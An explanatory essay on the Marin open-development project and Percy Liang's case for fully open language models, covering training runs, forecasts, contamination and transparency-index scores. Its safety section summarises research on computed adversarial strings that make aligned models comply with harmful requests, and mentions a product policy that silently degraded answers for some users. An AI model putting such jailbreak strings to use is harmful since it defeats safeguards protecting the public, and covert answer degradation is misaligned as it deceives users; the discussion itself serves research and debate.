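# Marin and Percy Liang's case for fully open AI development

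## What is Marin, and what does it open that other projects do not?

Marin is a research project that trains large language models in public. David Hall, a research engineer, and Percy Liang, the computer scientist who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), began it at Stanford in 2024. The nonprofit Open Athena now employs Marin's full-time engineers. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several groups publish foundation models with everything needed to study them. Marin also publishes its development work as it happens, including the parts that fail. Liang argues that this serves science, accountability and safety.

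Developers train a language model by showing it text and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token. A token is usually a short word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. By the end, a developer has the weights, training data, code and a history of many decisions, and projects differ in how much of this they share.

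### From closed model to open development

A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are mostly closed. Outsiders can send text to the developer's service and read the response, and the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Examples in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by Lambert, who helped build one of the projects most similar to Marin, include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Outsiders can run such a model on their own machines, keep it after the developer abandons it, inspect its internals and retrain it for new purposes. Licences vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Meta attaches branding rules and a use policy to Llama. Chinese companies dominate this group. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open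 and closed* (2026), Lambert wrote that without two American releases in October 2026, more than twenty Chinese models would have outranked the best Western one.

An outsider can learn little from weights alone about how a model came to be the way it is. If a model answers a test question well, for example, an outsider cannot tell from the weights whether it has the skill or the question was in its training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others can search the data, change one thing and train again. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended that definition to AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. Open weights under a permissive licence give most of the freedom to use and share a system and some of the freedom to modify it, but they fall short on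 the freedom to study it. The Initiative requires detailed information about the training data, but not all of the data. Marin uses "open source" more strictly, to mean that weights, training code and training data are all public without restrictive licences.

Lambert puts Marin in the fully open group, along with EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)'s OLMo models and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the groups because Nvidia releases much but not all of the data.

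Some of these projects are more active than others. Pythia dates from 2023, and researchers still use it, but its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Ai2 remains active, and on 30 November 2026 it released five small models with 1,707 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from different points in training). Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters (weights), which is a good size for a university laboratory but much smaller than frontier models. Ai2's earlier Olmo 3 reached 32 billion.

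Marin adds open development, which means making the research process public while it happens and letting outsiders take part. Kilaru and Hall, in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (2025), call this an "open lab". An outsider can object to a plan before the team uses computing time on it, see a run go wrong the day it happens, propose an experiment, or hold the team to a forecast. Marin differs from earlier projects in degree. Meta published a logbook with its OPT model in 2022, and Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) points out that BLOOM and OLMo had already released logs and checkpoints. Those projects published a great deal around a release, whereas Marin works in the open by default, before anyone knows whether there will be anything worth releasing.

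### One run from plan to record

A Marin experiment starts with a question and a plan, posted as an issue on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. Someone then writes and submits the code for the experiment, which others can review in public before it runs. During the run, measurements stream to a public page on Weights & Biases, a logging service. The team then records the result, whatever it is. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with their issues, logs and conclusions. Some of the conclusions are modest. For example, after testing a filter for question-and-answer text, the team noted that it seemed to help and called the matter "a loose end".

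The 32B model, which has 32 billion parameters, shows how the process works when a training run has problems. Its plan is issue 1295, and its code is named exp1295_32b to match. Marin trained it mostly over the summer of 2025, starting from the recipe that had worked for a model a quarter of the size. For about 70,000 steps of roughly 33 million tokens each, training went roughly as expected, except that the loss kept jumping and falling back, far more often than in the smaller run.

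After Liang posted the curve, Marin recorded the responses in its public log: some people thought the run was already doomed, others hedged, and a few trusted advisers said in private that things were probably fine. The team sided with the optimists, which was not unreasonable because the model recovered quickly from each spike and was well ahead of the 8B model for the same amount of computation.

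The team tried some remedies. Large corrections to the weights tended to come just before a spike, so at step 56,400 the team lowered the cap on the gradient, the signal that determines each correction, from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200, it began to clip any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. Luca Soldaini, who works on OLMo, suggested skipping such steps, and the team added that too. These measures made the spikes smaller but didn't end them. The team also accidentally turned off clipping for a few thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse.

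Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not properly recover. The team rebuilt the internal state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and this worked for a few thousand steps. It then tried a different optimizer, Muon, which looked better until the loss began to climb.

Marin eliminated the spikes by changing the model's design. In the attention mechanism, a model compares a "query" vector for one token with "key" vectors for others, and if these vectors grow too large, the comparisons become extreme. QK-Norm rescales both before comparing them. Marin kept the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps, and continued training. The recovery took about 6.5 billion tokens according to the log, or about 10 billion according to the later retrospective, a tiny part of the run in either case.

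Openness contributed less to this than one might hope. Some advisers gave correct warnings, but others offered reassurance, and the team had no good way to tell which to believe. Soldaini's tip did not fix the problem. The fix was QK-Norm, which came from the open literature rather than from people following the run live. The OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already described it in published reports. Marin's engineers knew of it but had left it out because the 8B model and a trial at 70B had been stable without it, a decision they later put down to hubris. Open development did leave a dated account of the remedies that failed, with a curve for each, which papers on finished models tend to cover in much less detail.

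Marin discarded its first attempt at the final training phase, about 1.07 trillion tokens of training, because test questions had got into the data and the examples were poorly shuffled. To avoid storing a huge table of positions, the software moved the example at position *x* in a dataset of *N* examples to position (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*, where *a* and *N* share no common factor. Every example then appears exactly once, but related examples can end up bunched together if *a* is very small or very large. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted abruptly although nobody had changed the mix of data. Marin replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a scrambling method that mixes positions much more thoroughly, and ran the phase again.

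The finished model averaged 65.2 on Marin's 19 tests. OLMo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model of its size, averaged 63.2, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 68.1. Ai2 released Olmo 3 32B soon afterward. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a post by Marin's team on Google's blog, reports that Marin's model matches Olmo 3 32B in overall win rate but trails it in mathematics and coding.

### From one engineer to ten

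The project's aim in 2024 was to match Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small open-weight model, with a fully open one. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to Google's AI chips, supplied the computing power. Marin launched publicly in May 2025 with its 8B model, releasing the model, data and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Hall, in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), reports that the new model matched or exceeded Llama on 16 of 19 tests. Google's post gives the count as 14 of 19. Both are correct because Marin's table shows 14 wins, two ties and three losses. The averages were 66.6 and 65.3, and one win was by a tenth of a point, so "matched" is the safer word. Marin also cautions that questions from many of these tests appear in both models' training data.

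By June 2025 Marin was down to one full-time engineer, advised by a few doctoral students. That engineer kept the 32B run going while mostly working on other things. Hall concluded that the project had done about as much as one person with borrowed machines could. Jeff Hammerbacher offered to take Marin into Open Athena, the nonprofit he heads. He and three others, including the investor David Siegel, had founded it in 2024 to bring frontier AI capabilities to academia. Marin joined in the summer of 2025 and grew from one full-time worker to ten within about a year.

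Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Marin's two largest runs by computation have therefore both depended on gifts from chip makers or people close to them. Liang also has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells services for training and running open models. These ties don't undermine the published record, which anyone can check, but the project can stay open only as long as others pay for it.

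### Forecasts made in advance

Preregistration means publishing an experiment's plan or predicted result before running it. Marin applies this to the final loss of its large runs. The method relies on scaling laws, the regularity with which loss falls as computation grows. In a common form,

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the number of operations in training, *E* is a floor that no amount of computation gets under, and *A* and α come from fitting the curve to small runs. One then reads off the loss for a run hundreds of times larger. Anyone can draw a curve through a result that is already known. A number posted beforehand can be wrong in public.

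Marin has a decent record of forecasting the results of its training runs. The largest model in Delphi, a family Marin built for this purpose, has 25 billion parameters. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* puts the forecast error for that model at 0.2 percent and reports that the forecast used 300 times less computation than the run itself. Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) gives the preregistered loss for a model of 129 billion parameters as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, but within 1 percent of the forecast.

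These percentages make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are. One percent of 2.252 is about 0.023, but much of the 2.252 is a floor that no design choice could have changed. If the floor were 1.7, for example, the same error would be about 4 percent of the part that training can affect. That is still a good forecast. Loss is also not the same as usefulness. Delphi includes a method for forecasting some test scores, but it requires a further step of estimation.

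The forecasts also influence what Marin builds. Dial, who led the design of the newest model, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that a forecast is meaningful only if the team launches a design it trusts to scale predictably. Marin therefore stayed close to designs that had already run without spikes. This is probably both good discipline and a constraint on bolder research.

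Snowball, a model of 67 billion parameters, also landed within 1 percent of its target, but that predictability did not make it competitive. On 29 October 2026, Marin released a version of it trained for practical use. Feuer, in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026), estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. This is Marin's own estimate, made under a public evaluation policy, and it puts Snowball at about the level of GPT-OSS, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Feuer also notes that Snowball was the first Marin model to which researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena made substantial contributions, including Harshit Varma and Donghyun Lee of UC Berkeley and Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Center, so for Marin's first two years outsiders mostly watched and commented.

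### The 535B model

Marin's largest model, Marin 535B-A23B, has 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion, or roughly 4 percent, are active for any one token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Two further experts process every token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights must still be stored because the next token may need different experts. At two bytes per parameter, they take up more than a terabyte.

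The active parameters allow a rough estimate of the computation. Each one takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when training works out the correction. Multiplying six by the active parameters and by the tokens gives

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Huxiu gives a planned figure of 2.7 × 10²⁴ for a slightly larger count of 18.75 trillion tokens. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, which may explain part of the difference. The rule gives the following figures for Marin's other models.

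| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest Delphi | 25 billion | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | 9 × 10²² |
| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
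| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The 535B run took only about twice as much computation as the 32B run. Much of the progress comes from getting more out of each operation. On the tests Marin used to launch the 32B model, Snowball beats that model with a tenth of the computation.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That upper limit is forty times Marin's figure, so the gap for those models is smaller than that, possibly much smaller. Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every Claude model, and comparing operations doesn't account for how well each developer uses them.

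The run began in August 2026 on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, finished on 5 November, ahead of Open Athena's planned date of 1 December. Two weeks into the run, Hall said it was going "almost boringly well". Before the outcome was known, the team posted a forecast on the run's GitHub page of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. The team described the forecast as a lower bound on performance because it meant to keep improving the model during the run, and it did change the data mix. A score better than forecast would be weaker evidence for the scaling law than the Delphi result was, since the improvements could have made up for an error in the law. As of early December 2026, it is unclear how close the final score came to the forecast and whether the finished weights are available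 for download.

Full openness is also less useful in practice for a model this large, because hardly any university could pay to rebuild it. Rebuilding it would take those 768 chips about 80 days, or around 1.5 million chip-hours. The preparatory work is more affordable. Before launch, Marin trained four smaller models, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, to fit its forecast and look for faults. According to Huxiu, these models exposed abnormal gradients, which the team then fixed, and training them took about 1 percent of the computation used in the final run.

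## Why does Percy Liang say openness serves science, accountability and safety?

Liang made most of his case in autumn 2024, some months before Marin's public launch. In an interview with Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's publishing arm, he argued that nobody can interpret a model's test results without knowing about its training data. He also said that competition and the fear of lawsuits lead companies to hide that information, and that "openness is essential for safety". On 18 November 2024 he lectured at Berkeley on what researchers can do with different kinds of access. The published notes, *Open-Source and Science in the Era of Foundation Models* (2024), compare a researcher who can only send prompts to a closed model to a cognitive scientist, who measures behaviour from outside. A researcher who has the weights is like a neuroscientist, who can look at what happens inside,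 and one who also has the data and code is like a computer scientist, who can build the system and question every part of it.

His emphasis has since moved from what a project releases to how the project works. In 2024 he praised OLMo, Pythia and others for publishing code, weights, checkpoints and at least some data, but told his Berkeley audience that fully open models were far weaker than the best closed and open-weight ones. His invited talk at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, on 25 April 2026 was titled "Marin: Open Development of Frontier AI". That September, Open Athena gave a reason for aiming at the frontier, saying that scientists can fully understand this technology only by building and studying state-of-the-art models. Liang's remarks on safety come from the 2024 interview, and open-weight models have become much more capable since then.

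### Test scores and hidden training data

A test should show how well a model handles questions it has not seen. Researchers used to choose both the training set and the test set, and they kept the two separate. Now developers collect training text from the web, often without publishing it, and other people post tests there. Train-test overlap, when test questions also appear in the training data, can inflate a model's score. It can arise when a developer scrapes a published test, or when someone builds a test from text that was already public, such as Wikipedia. A developer may also store the questions that researchers send to its service and later train on them.

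Liang's example is GPT-4. OpenAI reported excellent results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outsider then tested the model, which solved all ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The sample is small, but the most likely explanation for so wide a gap is that the older problems were in the training data.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which has Liang among its seven authors, examined whether outsiders could check for overlap between training and test data in the flagship models of 30 developers. A model passed if its training data was available to anyone, or if its developer published overlap figures for the tests it reported and clearly described its method. Nine passed, three of them only after the researchers contacted the developers.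 Pythia, OLMo, StarCoder 2 and RedPajama-INCITE passed because their data was open. GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's model passed because their developers had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test material. The 21 that failed included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

Zhang and colleagues ask developers for training data or overlap figures. A closed developer can meet this standard by reporting the figures, while an open-weight developer that provides neither fails it. Their study therefore supports disclosure more directly than full openness.

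Published figures do require trust, though, and the usual method is crude. Most developers look for n-grams (runs of consecutive words or characters) that appear in both the test and the training data. Each developer chooses its own run length and threshold, which makes the figures hard to compare. The search also flags harmless stock phrases and misses translations and paraphrases. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study that needed a fully open model. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that reworded copies of test questions can make progress look greater than it is.

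Open data is still rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### What Marin's data pipeline reveals

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin prepared the data for its latest large training run. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text came from a few organizations, including Ai2, Nvidia and Hugging Face. Removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens. The software then looked for runs of 13 words that also appear in benchmarks and dropped every document it flagged, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. That is about 0.05 percent of the original text, but a benchmark may have only a few thousand questions,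 so even a tiny leak can make its scores unreliable.

Marin's filter relies on exact matching, so it misses a paraphrase that changes one word in every dozen. But because the sources and code are public, anyone can search the remaining text with a better method and publish what they find.

Benchmarks also influence Marin's choice of training data. The team sorts documents into 200 buckets, by 40 topics and five quality levels, and trains more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures of them. It then fits a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture, and uses it to decide how often to sample each bucket. Even if no test question leaks, this may favour the skills in those benchmarks over skills that nobody measured. Other developers probably do something similar, but Marin's readers can see which choices the benchmarks influenced.

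This kind of openness has drawbacks. Marin doesn't republish the datasets, so that their creators keep control of them. If a programmer asks Hugging Face to remove some code from its Stack v3 dataset, the next person to rebuild Marin's data won't get that code. Held accepts that this means the full dataset can't be reproduced exactly. Marin also has to work with what other people make public. Feuer reports that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and that other new laboratories have bought closed datasets instead.

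### How much science needs more than weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which conclusions each level of access can support. A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce an answer that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. It is a poor basis for more general claims because the developer may change it without notice. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 percent. Hidden instructions, filters and search tools may also affect the answers, so a researcher can't tell how much of the result comes from the model itself.

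Closed services also usually return only text, while many tests need probabilities. In one example, a camper forgot her pillow and stuffed an old sweater with something. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if the model would have generated neither word.

Downloading a model's weights mostly solves these problems. A researcher can keep one version, run it without the extra components and see every probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights suffice for evaluating and comparing models and for many studies of their internal workings, although results can still mislead when the overlap between training and test data is unknown. To study why a model learned what it did, researchers may also need its data, checkpoints or training code. Much of Liang's scientific argument therefore supports open weights,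 and the additional argument for full openness rests mainly on questions about how training shapes behaviour.

Those questions can take a lot of computing power to answer. To show that a dataset caused some behaviour, a researcher would ideally remove it and train the model again. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* estimates that the United States would need several clusters, each with more than 10,000 data-centre chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, to lead in open models. Few research groups have anything close to that. Liang raised the problem himself at Berkeley, asking whether results from small models would hold at a larger scale and where researchers would get the computing power.

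Researchers can also use an open model without a full rerun. They can search the data and compare checkpoints cheaply, or use the same platform for smaller projects. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, a one-billion-parameter model of genomes built on Marin's platform, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 despite using about 1,980 times less training computation.

Some advocates also argue that open science leads to faster progress. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) credits a culture of shared tasks, code and benchmarks with advances from digit recognition in the 1960s to protein structure prediction. The recent history of language models fits this argument less well. In his Berkeley lecture, Liang described capabilities rising steeply while access fell almost as steeply. Closed laboratories have benefited from ideas that others published, but progress did not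 stop when they became more secretive.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Accountability requires that people outside the company can find out what went wrong and why. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that open weights don't allow this. He calls open weights "open distribution", because people can run the model but can't see what its developer trained it on. He says they can't study how the data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations.

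That is slightly too strong, since outsiders can measure unfair behaviour without the training data. Suppose a model gives worse medical answers about one group of patients. An auditor can measure the gap using the weights or a closed service, but would struggle to find the cause. With the data and code, the auditor can search for the relevant texts, see which datasets they came from, and check whether a quality filter removed the better ones. Checkpoints may show when the gap appeared. For a Marin model, the auditor can also read the discussion in which the team chose the filter. Ai2 reports that researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins have used Olmo's weights, internal representations and training data to study demographic bias in clinical applications.

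Such a search may still fail to find the cause. According to the notes on Liang's lecture, it is hard to work out how data and design produce a model's behaviour, even with full access.

Weights alone are enough for some kinds of accountability. In the same lecture, Liang described a way to test whether one developer built its model from another's. It uses the fact that one can reorder the hidden units in a network without changing what the network computes. If two developers trained their models independently, the first model's weights should match the second's no better in their original order than in a shuffled one. The test therefore shuffles the units many times and calculates

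*p* = Pr[sim(perm(*θ*₁), *θ*₂) > sim(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)]

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two sets of weights, "perm" shuffles the hidden units and "sim" measures similarity. A very small *p* means that shuffling almost always makes the match worse, which is strong evidence that the models are related. Nobody needs the training data for this.

Companies have reasons to avoid deeper scrutiny. Liang told Air Street Press that they don't want to give away a competitive edge or invite costly litigation, such as the dispute between OpenAI and the *New York Times*. A developer that opens its data also gives potential plaintiffs more evidence, so it has an incentive to keep the data closed. Liang saw some hope in regulation and pointed to AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

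Closed laboratories could instead let selected outsiders inspect their work. This weakens the argument that accountability requires public release, and it may let evaluators learn things about a frontier company that they could not learn from any open project. However, the company chooses the evaluators, and the public has to rely on what they report. Anyone can examine an open model, including critics whom its developer would never have invited.

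### Is openness "essential for safety"?

In the 2024 interview, Liang denied that there was any trade-off between openness and safety. He first pointed to research that might not have happened without open weights such as Llama's. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a study on his Berkeley reading list, Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings often worked on closed models too, so both defenders and attackers learned about a shared weakness.

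This supports releasing weights, but not necessarily data. Ai2's examples make a better case for full openness. The finding about reworded test questions matters for safety because people may rely on an inflated score when deciding whether a model is fit for use. The Northeastern and Johns Hopkins researchers also examined whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. A third group, which included scientists from MD Anderson Cancer Center, used Olmo 3 and a search engine for large bodies of text to study how models reason about drug names. Ai2 says a fully open model was essential in every case, though as Olmo's developer it has an interest in saying so. These are useful studies of reliability, but they don't address the catastrophic risks that worry many opponents of open release.

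Liang next argued that much of the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux, Apache and MySQL, which he considers more secure and more trusted because people can inspect it. The comparison works better for Marin's data and code than for its weights. A programmer can read source code and fix a faulty line, and users have reason to install the fix because the fault endangers them. Nobody can read weights in the same way, and a person who wants help with an attack has no reason to replace a model that provides it.

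A developer can change a closed model for everyone who uses it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models itself, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible. It recommends releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Open data and code can help developers avoid a known fault in the next model, but they don't remove it from copies of the old one.

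Liang replied to such worries that testers routinely get past the safeguards on closed models within hours. This shows that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee against misuse, but developers of closed models can still watch for misuse, block accounts and repair the safeguards afterward. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that openness can make people less safe, even when the developer means well, if nobody can track misuse and act on it. Liang's claim of "no trade-off" therefore seems too strong, even if he was right that open models had so far added little risk.

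He also said that people who believe the most catastrophic predictions shouldn't build models at all. But someone can consistently think a dangerous model is worth building if its developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

### Who controls the models

Liang's last argument about safety is that if only a few companies hold the best models, they decide who can use them and for what. Openness lets many more people build on models, customize them, host them and distil them, which usually means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), gives the example of Anthropic, which had a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Governments can also cut off access. Landay points to the Commerce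 Department order that forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

Open weights largely solve this problem, because a hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. The training data helps with customization. A model trained further on new material may lose older skills, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Liang notes that this is a risk for anyone who lacks the original data, since a common remedy is to mix some of it back in.

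Spreading the power to train new frontier models is harder. Konwinski puts the full cost of one in the billions of dollars. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't favour unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, but concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the largest companies' budgets. Marin's published recipes reduce the expertise a newcomer needs, but not the number of chips.

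Liang has a financial interest in this debate because he co-founded Together AI, which sells services for open models. The company developed RedPajama-INCITE, one of the four models that passed the overlap study because their data was open, and Liang praised RedPajama in the interview. Readers can check that result because the study's criteria and the data are public. His commercial interest also fits open weights better than full openness, since a company can host a model without its training data. Opponents of open models have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi finds it easy to attribute OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to open models to the threat those models pose to the companies' valuations.

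## Does the Foundation Model Transparency Index support the case?

Liang's argument about accountability assumes that companies tell the public too little about their models, and his case for full openness also assumes that publishing the weights doesn't fix this. CRFM has gathered evidence on both points since 2023 through the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores AI companies on 100 disclosure indicators. Liang is one of its authors. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), he and three colleagues distinguish openness from transparency. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, while a company is transparent if it tells the public a lot about its practices. A company can therefore release open models without being transparent, and vice versa.

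### How the index works

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 questions cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

One indicator is whether the company has disclosed the size of its training data. In the 2024 edition, a figure as rough as "4 trillion tokens" was enough to earn the point. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) records that IBM earned it by answering "2.5 trillion tokens". That answer gives the amount of text IBM used but doesn't let anyone inspect the text, so a company can earn a transparency point and still fall well short of openness.

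For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies with prominent models, looking for a mix of regions, business types and kinds of model. They left out nonprofits and universities, and therefore Marin and Ai2, because these organizations' practices naturally differ from those of companies. Seven companies agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The team wrote the reports for six others that it thought too important to omit, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using only information those companies had published, which an AI agent helped find. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, declined or didn't reply. One company explained that it doesn't see itself as an AI developer.

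Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could dispute them or disclose more. This process raised the average score by nearly ten points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19.

### Three editions, three averages

In the first edition, Stanford CRFM (2023) scored ten companies using only public information. The average score was 37, and the highest was 54. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team asked companies to write their own reports, which could include unpublished facts. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. It fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition, published in December 2025. Wan and colleagues expect to produce a 2026 edition, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

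The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 36 are reworked versions of old ones, and 55 are new. The team also made the scoring stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The team also scored a different set of companies in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points on average, so about two-thirds of the drop comes from the change in companies. The team had to write the 2025 reports for two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, which probably lowered their scores. The six companies in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, which suggests they have not fallen back to their 2023 level,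 though the tests were too different for a firm comparison.

Individual companies' disclosures are better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports for the index also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

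### Do open weights bring disclosure?

The 2025 scores, with some facts about each company, are as follows.

| Company and flagship model | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Both | FMTI team | 46 |
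| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Both | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Both | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Both | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | Consumers | FMTI team | 14 |
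| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Both | FMTI team | 14 |

The averages for the two kinds of developer are

open: (95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) / 5 = 50

closed: (72 + 46 + 41 + 39 + 35 + 18 + 14 + 14) / 8 ≈ 34.9

The open developers' average score is about 15 points higher than the closed developers', but most of that lead comes from IBM. Without IBM, the open average drops to 38.8 and the lead to about four points. Also removing Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, widens the lead to about nine. The open developers' median is lower, at 32 compared with 37 for the closed ones. With only thirteen companies, these figures can't establish that releasing weights makes a developer more forthcoming.

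The open developers also fall into two very different groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, average 30. (One passage in the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3, which don't match its final scores.)

Whether a company sells mainly to businesses predicts its score better than its release policy does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, compared with less than 29 for the other nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the model's data and safeguards. A high score can therefore help sell the model. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the runner-up.

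The detailed results support Liang's distinction between open weights and full openness better than the averages do. All five open developers earned at least three-quarters of the points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and design, while six of the eight closed ones earned none. This makes sense, since anyone who has the weights can work out much of this anyway. But of the five indicators on the properties of the training data, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned only the one for stating the data's size, and AI21 Labs earned none. Only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. Mozilla's finding about missing data recipes suggests that little had changed by August 2026.

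The results on risk support Liang's case less well. Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed, earned 60 percent of the points for disclosing risks and 80 percent for disclosing how they reduce them. Among the three best-known open-weight developers, DeepSeek and Meta earned 20 percent on risks and Alibaba earned nothing. Meta and Alibaba also earned nothing on how they reduce risks. The two closed companies disclosed more about what they had done to address misuse than the three open-weight developers did.

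### What Writer's score shows

Wan and colleagues list Writer's flagship model, Palmyra X5, as closed, yet the company came second in the index. It earned every point for disclosing its use of computing power and for data on how people use its models. It even disclosed that the model cost around 7 to 8 million dollars to build. A government or a large customer could therefore demand this kind of information without requiring anyone to publish weights.

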